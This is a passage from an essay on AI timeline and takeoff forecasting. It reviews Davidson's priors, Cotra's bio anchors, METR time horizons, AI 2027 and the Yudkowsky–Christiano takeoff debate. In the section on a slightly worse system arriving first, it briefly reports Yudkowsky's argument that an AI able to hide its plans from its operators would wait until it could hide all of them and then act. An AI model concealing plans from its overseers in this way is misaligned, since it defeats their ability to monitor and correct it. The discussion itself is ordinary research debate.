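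Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures. In that case, Alexander says, people could make themselves safer from the alien starship by thinking of more things the aliens might want. Alexander's own rule, that a completely uncertain statement deserves 50%, has a similar flaw. If a ball's colour is unknown, the rule gives a 50% chance that it is red, and the same for blue and for green. In both cases, the answer depends on how many options a person lists.

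Cowen can fairly reply that he never said AI would be fine, only that arguments of this kind shouldn't move people much. But under the editor's formula, a forecaster who distrusts the particulars just falls back on the class average, so Cowen still needs a reference class. His claim that "we should take the plunge" is also a judgment about the long run.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *Response to Tyler Cowen's Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* thought Cowen had answered the wrong argument. The long-run effects of nuclear power are hard to foresee, but an engineer can still say that a certain reactor design might melt down. Many arguments about dangerous AI are like the engineer's, claiming that a system with certain properties would soon escape control. Cowen himself grants that people can predict short-term effects, though imperfectly. Still, the engineer's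 prediction rests on tested physics, which theories about superhuman AI lack.

### Growth that slows down

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against one specific causal story instead of distrusting all of them. *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. The claim requires growth to stay very fast for a long time, which Thorstad says is rare enough that its supporters need to provide strong evidence. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow: good ideas get harder to find, one slow step can hold up a whole process, physical resources run out, and each doubling of computing power tends to bring only a modest gain in ability.

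Small differences in the rate of improvement can lead to very different outcomes. If each generation of AI designs a successor 10% better than itself, the hundredth successor is about 14,000 times better than the original. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is a tenth smaller than the one before (9%, then 8.1%, and so on), no successor is ever more than about 2.7 times better than the original.

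Thorstad's best-known evidence comes from computer chips. Keeping up Moore's law took about 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s, because each doubling was harder than the last. Yet chips improved more than a millionfold over the same period. Yudkowsky's old objection to Moore's law applies here, because if the researchers had been programs running on those chips, the supply of research would have grown far more than 18-fold. Thorstad's argument then depends on his other reasons, since a millionfold increase in computing power might yield far less than a millionfold increase in useful research, and chip designers still have to wait for factories to make and test their designs. His case raises the burden of proof for a rapid singularity, but it doesn't show that less dramatic AI would be harmless, and several of his premises are causal claims that new data could overturn.

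### A forecaster's unease

Nuño Sempere, a member of the successful forecasting group Samotsvety, explained in his 2023 post *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* why he felt uneasy about estimates such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He still considered the risk important, but objected to treating doom as nearly certain.

One of his reasons was that the arguments chain together many steps that use imprecise concepts, so small doubts about each step add up. Yudkowsky's complaint about Pat Modesto multiplying probabilities applies here too. A conclusion can also be true even when one argument for it fails.

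Sempere's more original point is that a community worried about AI looks hard for reasons to worry and spreads the good ones, so people hear a skewed selection of arguments. Suppose there are twenty decent arguments on each side, but people have written up all twenty for high risk and only two for low risk. A newcomer who judges every argument fairly will still find ten times as many for high risk. The newcomer should change their estimate less than the arguments seem to warrant, but can't tell how much less without knowing which arguments nobody has written up. Sempere also worried that social pressure inside the community discouraged people from expressing doubt.

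Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint in their 2024 essay. They argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that a high estimate of doom has become a sign of membership among people who work on AI safety. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 critique on LessWrong, raises the same kind of suspicion about their own essay, suggesting that it remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

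## Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive

A forecast of AGI that makes fewer causal claims gives a sceptic like Sempere fewer to doubt. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, took this idea nearly to its limit in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021). He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, the year usually given for the start of AI research, and who has heard only how much labour and computing went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what chance this person should give, in 2021, to AGI by the end of 2036. Davidson counts a system as AGI only if it costs no more than a person doing the same work.

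### Sixty-four failed years

After 64 years without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance in the sixteen years to 2036. But because the rule gives the first try a one-half chance of success, in 1956 it would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, or 99% if each month counted as a try.

Davidson kept the structure of the rule but let the forecaster choose the starting point:

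chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance that the first year of work succeeds, n is the number of failed years since, and v measures how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate. A larger v makes failures count for less. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson also preferred a v of about 1 but set N at 300, which makes next year's chance 1/364. The chance of sixteen more failures is then 363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379, or 363/379, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%.

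He based the 300 on four reference classes:

| Reference class | What Davidson took from it | Chance of success in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Eleven past successes took a median of 75 years | Above 1/3000; 1/300 on a cautious reading, 1/50 on an optimistic one |
| Transformative technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | He counted ten, and expected fewer than 0.5 of them to arrive per decade | Below 1/100 |
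| Inventions that transformed work and society | He assumed there had been two | Below 1/130 |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | Mathematicians solve about one open conjecture in 170 each year | About 1/170 |

Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant and the last the least, though the last has the best data. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and combined them using his own judgment. He also tried to allow for a bias in the first class, which contains only successes.

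The forecast depends heavily on the assumed chance of AGI in the first year. A chance of 1/50 gives a 12% probability of AGI by 2036, while 1/3000 gives 0.5%. The 64 years without AGI matter much less, because someone who thought in 1956 that it would take centuries learns little from them. Davidson concluded that anyone who puts the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5% must be assuming it was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

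Davidson also counted tries by growth in research or computing power instead of by years. If each 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI is one try, the central estimate for 2036 doubles to 8%. If each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system is one try, it rises to 15%, because computing power was growing so quickly that many tries would fit into a few years. But counting tries in computing power assumes that computing power drives progress, which is a causal claim. Davidson's estimates rose as he included such claims. He averaged the versions, with some weight on AGI being impossible, and estimated a probability of about 8% by 2036 (with a plausible range of 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100.

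The method's main weakness is that progress short of AGI barely changes its forecast. On the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI in the next year was 1/364 at the start of 2021 and had fallen to 1/369 by the start of 2026. ChatGPT and systems that write most of a programmer's code appeared in those years, but the forecaster in isolation would have known only that AGI had not arrived. Davidson listed this among the method's faults and offered his figures as a starting point for people who would then add such evidence.

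### Six ways to count a brain

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast relies much more on causes than Davidson's does. A note in *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to Davidson's report from Epoch AI, a group that studies AI trends, calls his method an outside view and hers an inside view. Cotra assumed that computing power was the main obstacle to advanced AI and estimated when someone could afford enough of it to train a "transformative model", one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

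The first step was to estimate how much computing the training would take with the methods of 2020. Computer scientists count this in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations, and GPT-3, the leading language model of that year, took about 10²³. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra looked to the one thing known to have produced general intelligence, the evolution and growth of the human brain. As Epoch AI explain in their summary, it isn't obvious what counts as "training" a brain, so she used six answers and weighted them by plausibility:

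| Anchor | What it counts | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a brain-sized network on tasks that give feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a network with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same brain-sized network, with feedback after minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
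| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | The computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

Cotra's second step was to estimate when a developer could afford that much computing, by extending three trends. She assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years, that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that spending on the largest training runs would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the richest country. Together, the two steps gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. She rounded her median to 2050.

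Cotra's forecast combines a causal claim (enough computation produces intelligence), three trends taken from past data, and a reference class with a single member, the human brain. One reader of her post *Draft report on AI timelines* compared her method to a climate model, and compared extending a graph of AI performance to drawing a line through past temperatures. The reader objected to averaging her date with one based on economic growth. The reader argued that someone who thought data mattered more than computing power should change the inputs and run the model again.

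### Two unknown factors out of three

Yudkowsky answered Cotra's report with a long dialogue, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), subtitled "The Trick That Never Works". It opens in 1988 with Hans Moravec, who had estimated that the brain performs about 10¹³ operations a second, that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and that human-level AI would arrive around the same time. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, close to Moravec's forecast, but nobody had built human-level AI.

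Yudkowsky's explanation is that the arrival date depends on three factors:

- how much computing power is available, which forecasters can graph
- how fast people learn to design AI, which is much harder to measure
- how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge, about which people know almost nothing

The forecast fails if any one of the three is unknown. He illustrates this with a joke law under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the Earth drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world would end without knowing today's minimum.

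He also thinks we can learn very little about the third factor from brains. A brain runs on about 20 watts, and nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because chips and neurons use energy so differently. He argues that they use computation just as differently.

Much of the dialogue concerns Chris Humbali, Pat Modesto's cousin, who argues for humility and reference classes. Humbali accepts that Moravec's argument has gaps but insists that 2010 is still a base rate. He thinks anyone unsure of their own model should centre their forecast on that year and widen the range. In a scene set around 2006, he drops Moravec's figure, adopts someone else's estimate of 10⁴³ operations for the whole of evolution, and makes the same argument about it.

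Yudkowsky returns to his 2010 condition that the cases must be similar enough. He says that people designing an AI aren't doing what evolution did, and that widening the range around an irrelevant number doesn't help. This is a fair criticism of anyone who uses the brain as Humbali does, but Cotra had at least given a causal reason for thinking the brain relevant.

Yudkowsky claims that Cotra's estimate of when AGI will arrive contains almost no information, but also that it is predictably too late. He raises the best objection to this position himself, through an imaginary Open Philanthropy spokesman who asks how both can be true. Yudkowsky concedes that there is "some justice to that" and answers that her method provides very little information about when AGI will arrive and that, separately, his own picture of AI leads him to expect it sooner than she does.

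Holden Karnofsky, by then a leader of Open Philanthropy, replied within weeks that Yudkowsky had mostly attacked a claim Cotra never made, that AGI would come from a giant version of GPT-3. As Karnofsky read her, she argued that if brute force would work by some date, then by that date somebody would have used it or found a cheaper way, so her forecast is a soft upper limit on the wait. As for the 20 watts, he said he would take an analysis of power seriously if AI had kept improving as its power use rose, as it had with more computing.

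Karnofsky also noticed that much of the dialogue was an argument from a reference class. Yudkowsky lists earlier forecasts based on biology, shows that they failed, and puts Cotra's among them. He also cites Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 forecast was about 2050, but Karnofsky's own median was forty years away. A reader fitted a line to old forecasts and found that it gave more than thirty years for a forecast made in 2020, but 25 years after he dropped every prediction of a date after 2100.

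Karnofsky didn't accept that Moravec belonged in a class of failures either. Most people in 1988 thought human-level AI was nowhere in sight, so if it arrives in the 2030s or even around 2060, Moravec's forecast of 2010 to 2020 will have been closer than theirs. That's true, but it would be true of any optimist, whatever their reasons, and the dispute was about whether counting operations is a good reason for optimism.

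### What went wrong with 2050

People can already check part of Cotra's forecast, because the growth she predicted for the 2020s has mostly happened. Scott Alexander reviewed it in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), using John Crox's comparison based on Epoch AI's data. The key quantity is effective compute, the computing power available for training multiplied by how efficiently the algorithms use it. Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of about 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7.

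Cotra was close on spending and on the price of chips, so she more or less foresaw the huge data centres of the past few years. She left out a smaller factor, that companies would also run each training job for longer. Her big error was in the algorithms, which she expected to become about 30% more efficient each year. Their efficiency instead rose by about 200% a year, tripling annually. On a logarithmic scale, this error accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

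A rough calculation shows what this does to a date. Suppose AGI needs 10³⁵ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, which is twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more than GPT-3 took and close to Cotra's most heavily weighted anchor. The waiting time from 2020 is 12 divided by the logarithm, to base ten, of the yearly growth:

- at 3.6 times a year, 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years
- at 10.7 times a year, 12 ÷ 1.029, or about 12 years

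Changing only the algorithmic figure gives about 13 years. The calculation is much simpler than Cotra's model, which used a range of targets and let the growth slow down, so the dates it implies (2042 and 2032) aren't hers. But it shows how an error in one yearly rate can move an arrival date by a decade. In 2023, Davidson published a more elaborate version of Cotra's model, which added AI's own contribution to AI research and moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the measured growth rates into Davidson's version, he got about 2030.

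Cotra based the mistaken estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, of how much computing it took to match a 2012 image-recognition program. By 2019 it took 44 times less, a halving every sixteen months. Cotra then assumed slower progress than that, partly because researchers can aim directly at a fixed test but not at a transformative model. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold depending on the task, and that it's slowest on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements. Matching a 2012 program was an easy task, so the largest known error in this causal model came from choosing the wrong reference class for one of its inputs.

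Cotra said she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model. The blogger Nostalgebraist pointed to this admission, but his main complaint was that the forecast depended on Moore's law continuing, a dependence that hasn't mattered so far. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. He also objected that she had entered the growth rates as single numbers. Giving each a range would have widened the final forecast and put more of its probability in the next few years.

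Yudkowsky's record here is mixed. He had said that nobody could graph the growth of knowledge, and Cotra's model got wrong the number that was meant to represent that growth. He had joked in the dialogue that an adjustable number like this must be how her model arrived at thirty years. He also thought her dates were too late, and nearly everyone who works on the question, including Cotra, now agrees.

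Yudkowsky expected that if developers scaled GPT-3's design up to the size of a brain, it would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He wrote this more than a year before GPT-4 came out, and today's models are far ahead of GPT-4. Their developers have added new kinds of training, so his literal claim about the old design hasn't had a clean test. Still, the companies' bet on scale has clearly done better than he expected. He also expected a new paradigm before AGI, unless AGI came very soon. Alexander doesn't think one has appeared. The nearest thing is the practice, from 2024 on, of letting models reason at length before they answer, which he considers too small a change to count.

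Nobody yet knows whether the brain was a useful guide. Alexander writes that Cotra's anchors fit how far AI has come and how far it seems to have left to go, and that dropping all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the result. He admits that this might be luck. He also counts the corrected model's agreement with current opinion in its favour, but that opinion could be wrong too, and Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, shares it. The growth rates have been tested, but Yudkowsky's third factor, how much computing AGI takes, can't be tested until somebody builds AGI.

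### METR's time horizons

A third way to forecast skips the brain and continues a measured trend in what AI systems can do. METR, a Berkeley research group that tests them, has people with the relevant skills do a set of software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve of this kind:

chance that the model succeeds = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs for a task, b sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's "time horizon", the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If b is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

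METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (2023), 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). The horizon doubled about every 196 days over the whole series, which starts in 2019, and every 89 days from 2024 on.

To get a date from this, a forecaster has to decide what horizon is long enough. Suppose it's a month of full-time work, about 167 hours, which is five doublings beyond Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. Those doublings would end in early 2027 at 89 days each, or in the summer of 2028 at 196 days each. A horizon of a full working year would arrive around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and around the middle of 2030 at the slower one.

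Extrapolating the trend in METR's time horizons depends on causal judgments, even though it looks like a forecast from past cases alone. The forecaster has to choose which stretch of the past to continue, and that choice shifts the forecast by a year and a half even for a one-month horizon. Someone who uses the recent rate presumably thinks that something changed in 2024, such as the arrival of models that reason before answering, and that the change will last. Choosing the horizon that AI must reach also requires a causal judgment. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, guessed that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development at a horizon of between a few weeks and a few months, but adds that this may correspond to a quite different number on METR's scale. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear tests of success, while a month of real work usually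 involves other people and changing goals.

In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at no less than 16 hours and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. This limit is a larger problem for forecasters than the correction METR made in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%, a third of a doubling or about a month of progress at the recent rate. Forecasters now have to extrapolate the trend from a point that nobody can measure well.

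### Bending the line

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* used METR's trend but didn't assume that the doubling time would stay constant. Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors gave substantial weight to a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They reasoned causally that going from one-week tasks to two-week tasks may take new skills, such as planning and noticing one's own mistakes, but a person who can manage a two-year project hardly needs new skills for a four-year one. They also argued that if AGI can handle tasks of any length that people can, its horizon has to become unlimited at some point, which can't happen if it keeps doubling at a steady rate.

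If the first doubling takes d months, then n doublings take d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1 months. However large n gets, the total stays under 10d. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the two assumptions compare as follows:

| Doublings needed | Months, if every doubling takes 4.5 | Months, if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 10 | 45 | 29 |
| 20 | 90 | 40 |
| 30 | 135 | 43 |
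| No limit | Never ends | 45 |

For the next few doublings, the two columns are too close to distinguish with noisy data. Further out, the forecast depends almost entirely on the assumption about shrinking doubling times.

A physicist who blogs as titotal made this point in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025). On the bent curve, the horizon becomes infinite within a few years almost wherever it starts. In the table, an AI model a million times worse needs 20 extra doublings, but going from 10 doublings to 30 adds only 14 months. titotal showed that the forecast barely changed even when he entered an absurdly short starting horizon. The forecast date therefore depends mainly on the curve's shape, and he thought the evidence for that shape was thin because several quite different curves fit METR's points about equally well. He also found faults in how the timeline model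 handled AI's contribution to AI research before full automation. He objected to people treating the timeline model as rigorous, not to rough models as such.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected the model, but kept the bend because he still found the causal argument for it convincing. The objection about absurd starting points isn't quite fair to him, since someone can believe that doublings get easier from about an hour upwards without believing that the same was true at a thousandth of a second. But the bend then rests on an argument about skills, with hardly any data from the range where it matters. Under Yudkowsky's weak inside view, one could conclude that progress should speed up at some point, but could not justify the 10% figure.

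The group replaced the model in December 2025. Its AI Futures Model returns to something like Cotra's approach, with effective compute driving progress and AI gradually taking over the work of improving AI. The group now uses METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute it takes to automate coding. The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one, mainly because the group now expected less help from AI before that point. Titotal had criticized the old model's treatment of this help, among other things.

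### Forecasts on the move

In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI takes over coding at the leading company in early 2027. By late 2025, Kokotajlo said that events were "going somewhat slower" than in the scenario, and eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported that his revised outlook put autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034. He now forecasts the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median for this milestone moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. Later in 2026, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

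Within about twelve months, Kokotajlo's dates moved later by a few years and then earlier by a year and a half. These changes show that the data only loosely constrain the date, because a few new test results and changed assumptions can shift it by as much as the time remaining until it. Davidson's calendar-year estimate is steady because it doesn't use those results.

The group also graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. It found that measurable quantities, such as test scores and revenue, had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. At that pace, a development predicted for two years into the scenario would take about three. These results are a weak test of the scenario's most important claim, that progress will speed up sharply once AI does most of the research, because the scenario predicted no such jump for 2025.

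Cotra, who now works at METR, erred in the opposite direction. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. On 14 January 2026 she published predictions for the year, and a month later she wrote on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the ones about software already looked much too conservative. When she made them, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest time horizon, at about five hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, reached about twelve, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026).

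She had also predicted that no AI would get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer, after AI systems had proved dozens of obscure theorems, she decided that this prediction had failed too. But when she scored her forecasts five months early, she found the outcome less clear than she had thought.

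## Forecasts of how fast the change will be

Forecasters who agree on the year when AI will match people can still expect very different things in the year after. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected one AI project to go from below human ability to far above it within weeks or hours, leaving it too far ahead for anyone to compete with. Hanson expected the economy to double every few weeks, but he thought many firms trading with one another would share the growth. Christiano later argued that the change would take years and that people would see it coming.

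### A chain reaction

Yudkowsky based his forecast on the feedback he expected once AI systems could improve AI. He compared it with the chain reaction in the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's behaviour depends on its multiplication factor k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. After 10,000 generations, a burst of fissions has almost died out if k is 0.999 but has grown about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. The two reactors would look nearly identical, so anyone who judged by their construction would have no warning of the growth.

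In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky framed the comparison as a question about returns, meaning how much extra ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself. His main evidence was human evolution. Brains roughly tripled in size over a few million years of ordinary natural selection, producing an animal that could do physics. He inferred that returns had not fallen steeply between our ape-like ancestors and us.

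Some arithmetic shows why the returns matter so much. Suppose AI does all the research on AI, and each doubling of its ability doubles the research done per month. If the next doubling needs f times as much research as the last one did, it takes f/2 times as long. With a first doubling of six months, the outcomes are:

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last (f) | Months for five doublings | Months for any number of doublings |
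|---|---|---|
| The same (1) | 12 | 12 |
| 1.6 times as much | 20 | 30 |
| Twice as much | 30 | No limit |
| 2.5 times as much | 49 | No limit |

The outcome depends on whether f is above or below two. For computer chips it was well below two, since an 18-fold rise in researchers over some 21 doublings means that each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before. But the arithmetic assumes research never has to wait for anything. If every doubling required a two-month training run, no doubling could take less than two months, however clever the researchers were. Yudkowsky's forecast would hold only if f was low and the waits were short, and in 2008 nobody had measured f for AI.

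Hanson doubted that any single insight could matter so much. He thought that intelligence consists mostly of knowing many things, and he admired Cyc, a project that had been entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand since 1984. If he was right, no team could get far ahead of the others, because nobody can acquire that much knowledge alone. He also expected the gains from the next jump in growth to spread, based on his reference class of past jumps. Early humans had replaced their rivals, but countries that industrialized late mostly got richer by copying the leaders.

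### A slightly worse system first

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) proposed a checkable definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year. The world economy now grows by 3 to 4% a year and takes about twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be the fastest worldwide growth in history.

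By this definition, even a forecast based on past cases, such as Hanson's, could predict a fast takeoff. If the next jump were as abrupt as the change to farming in his preferred model, then in about two weeks the economy would go from doubling every four years to doubling every year.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would already be extremely valuable, so people would use it, and the economy would speed up before the more powerful system arrived. By the same reasoning, if a developer can raise some sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worthwhile for someone to raise half as much to train one that would only transform the world.

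Yudkowsky accepted that a slightly worse AI would come first, but argued that a system with 95% of the final design need not have even 10% of its effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency used most of the same ideas and handled a tenth of the transactions. Chimpanzees share nearly all of our brain design, but they have not got even a tenth of the way to the Moon. He also argued that an AI that can hide 95% of its plans from its operators has good reason to wait, while one that can hide all of them has good reason to act, so a small gain in ability could completely change an AI's behaviour.

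Christiano had already answered the point about chimpanzees by arguing that natural selection did not favor apes for being economically useful, so their usefulness could leap when evolution happened to produce the right brain. He expected AI developers, who do aim for usefulness, to make their systems useful as early as they can. Yudkowsky replied that the leap still shows that, for some possible mind designs, a small change brings a huge gain in generality. Both points seem right, but neither settles how likely engineers are to reach such a design suddenly.

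They also disagreed about the moment when AI takes over its own improvement. One LessWrong reader thought a small equation would have helped them. In a version of it, q is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which people improve it, and r measures how well AI improves itself:

dq/dt = h + r·q

At first people do nearly all the work and quality rises in a straight line. Later AI's contribution, r·q, dominates and the rise is exponential. The change-over comes when r·q equals people's contribution, h, which makes progress exactly twice as fast as it was with people alone. The transition is continuous, although the curve later becomes almost vertical. Christiano thought the exponential form implausible and expected something steeper, with AI progress doubling in a year, and then, once AI does most of the work, in six months, three months, and so on. He argued that if machines could improve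 AI far faster than people could, they would have overtaken people earlier, when they were only slightly faster.

Christiano's forecast of a gradual takeoff depends on people using AI for research as soon as it helps. He said that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused or were unable to do so and then one day changed their minds. When asked how long the passage from subhuman to superhuman AI might take, Yudkowsky said anywhere from two hours to two years. Christiano ruled out two hours and thought two years likely, so the gap between them was narrower than their tone suggested.

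### Looking for sudden jumps

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, tried to measure how often technology leaps. Its researchers took a trend, such as the world's longest bridge span, and estimated how far each new record exceeded the level the trend predicted. They divided that gap by the usual yearly gain to express the leap in years of progress. The George Washington Bridge of 1931, for example, nearly doubled the previous record.

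*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined nearly forty trends and reported ten events that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at once. They included an Egyptian pyramid, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the atomic bomb, and a superconductor discovered in 1987. Many of the trends were chosen because somebody had suspected a jump in them, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

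If the trends in the study covered an average of a century each, ten jumps in about 4,000 years of trend would put the chance of a jump at about 0.25% in any given year and a little over 1% in any given five years. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose ideas had shaped Open Philanthropy's thinking on AI, used the study in roughly this way. He argued that AI might well improve itself at an accelerating pace, but that a huge algorithmic leap at the same time would be a separate miracle.

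Rob Bensinger, who worked with Yudkowsky at his institute, couldn't see why bridges were relevant to AI at all. He argued that whether an algorithm can reason like a scientist using little compute is a fact about computation, which no survey of ship sizes can reveal. Shulman answered that the survey is evidence of how ideas are distributed. He said that when thousands of people work on a problem, most progress has come from many modest ideas, including in computer science. Yudkowsky compared this approach to someone at the dawn of humanity measuring how high various animals could fly to estimate the odds of one leaving the atmosphere.

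The study gives a low starting probability that one invention will leap far ahead of its predecessors. It provides little evidence about the other route to a fast takeoff, in which modest improvements come faster and faster, because none of the ten inventions designed its own successor. A century of progress is also an odd threshold for AI. In a field that doubles its performance every year, a two-year leap would be a fourfold gain, but the study would not have counted it.

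### Go, chess and the size of a surprise

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about this for several days in an online chat, while Ajeya Cotra tried to work out where they really differed. Much of the argument concerned AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the European champion in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Yudkowsky had written at the time that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend and a sign that time might be short.

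Christiano compared AlphaGo with the earlier trend in Go programs, which had gained about one stone (a unit of handicap) a year since 1980 and had reached the level of a strong amateur by 2012. Four years later, the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion was four or five stones stronger. One of those stones came from using more hardware in play, so it was close to the trend. But AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version, gained about another eight stones. Christiano then repeated the calculation in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. Programs had been gaining 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012. That is sixteen years of progress in about five, which put it eleven years ahead of the trend. After allowing for hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he estimated that it was about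 ten years ahead, up from his earlier guess of five or six.

By his own reckoning, Yudkowsky's decade was about right. Christiano's explanation was that individual programmers and small teams wrote the best Go programs before DeepMind, and a large, well-funded laboratory can easily leap ahead in a field where hardly anybody has tried. He expected such leaps to become rare wherever many people were competing for a lot of money. They also discussed chess, which had attracted far more effort. Yudkowsky guessed that the ratings of chess engines had jumped a little with Deep Blue and again with DeepMind's programs. Christiano pointed to a long-running list of engine ratings, which he thought still needed one more data point to show the effect of neural networks. Yudkowsky said he had no strong opinion about the chess trend, so the comparison never really tested his views.

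Yudkowsky was more suspicious of measuring Go progress in stones. He said that someone looking back could try one measure after another until AlphaGo looked predictable. In this case he was wrong, because the Go graph had been drawn up before AlphaGo existed, and Shulman had used that kind of analysis to bet on AlphaGo before the match with Lee. Forecasters with good records had given AlphaGo only about a 20% chance of winning. Yudkowsky hadn't disagreed with them, though he grew nervous as the match approached.

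### Smoothness as a law or an effect of investment

Christiano claimed that competition removes jumps in progress, not that nature forbids them. If an inexpensive idea would bring an enormous gain, somebody in a crowded field has probably already had it, and what remains is a long series of smaller gains. His forecast therefore depended on a second forecast, that the world would invest heavily in AI well before AI became dangerous. He imagined spending in the trillions of dollars.

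Yudkowsky thought this described a better-run planet than Earth. He argued that important inventions here often come from people working slightly outside the areas that attract the most money, as the Wright brothers did. Investors had been slow to price in the pandemic, and nobody had built vaccine factories in advance. He saw no reason to think that the industry would have searched every path to AGI by the time one of them worked. He was applying the argument of his book about beating the experts to a whole industry.

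The Wright brothers are a weaker example of sudden change than Yudkowsky supposed. They flew in 1903, but aeroplanes carried few paying passengers until after the First World War. Cotra described Christiano's view as a prediction about things that many people are trying to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile. Almost nobody had been trying to improve height above the ground, and it could jump without disrupting the travel business. Yudkowsky answered that AGI may be more like the first flight than like the airline industry, and that the first AGI could kill everybody.

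Yudkowsky repeatedly accused people of choosing the trend after the fact. His best example came from Moravec's 1988 book, in which Moravec expected a supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 but a $1,000 computer to do so only by 2030. Yudkowsky took the earlier date as the forecast of AI, and Christiano took the later one, which still looked respectable. A reader could therefore pick whichever date from the same graph had aged better. Yudkowsky trusted the graph of computing power but not the conclusions people drew from it.

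A LessWrong reader gave an example from economics in which reasoning from causes predicted better than extrapolating the trend. By the 1960s economists had fitted a curve to past data in which unemployment was lower in years of higher inflation. Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps argued in 1967 and 1968 that the relationship would fail once people came to expect inflation. In the recession of 1973 to 1975 inflation and unemployment rose together. Yudkowsky had struggled to think of such a case in 2008, although Friedman and Phelps had a theory of how wages and prices are set, which people had been observing for a very long time.

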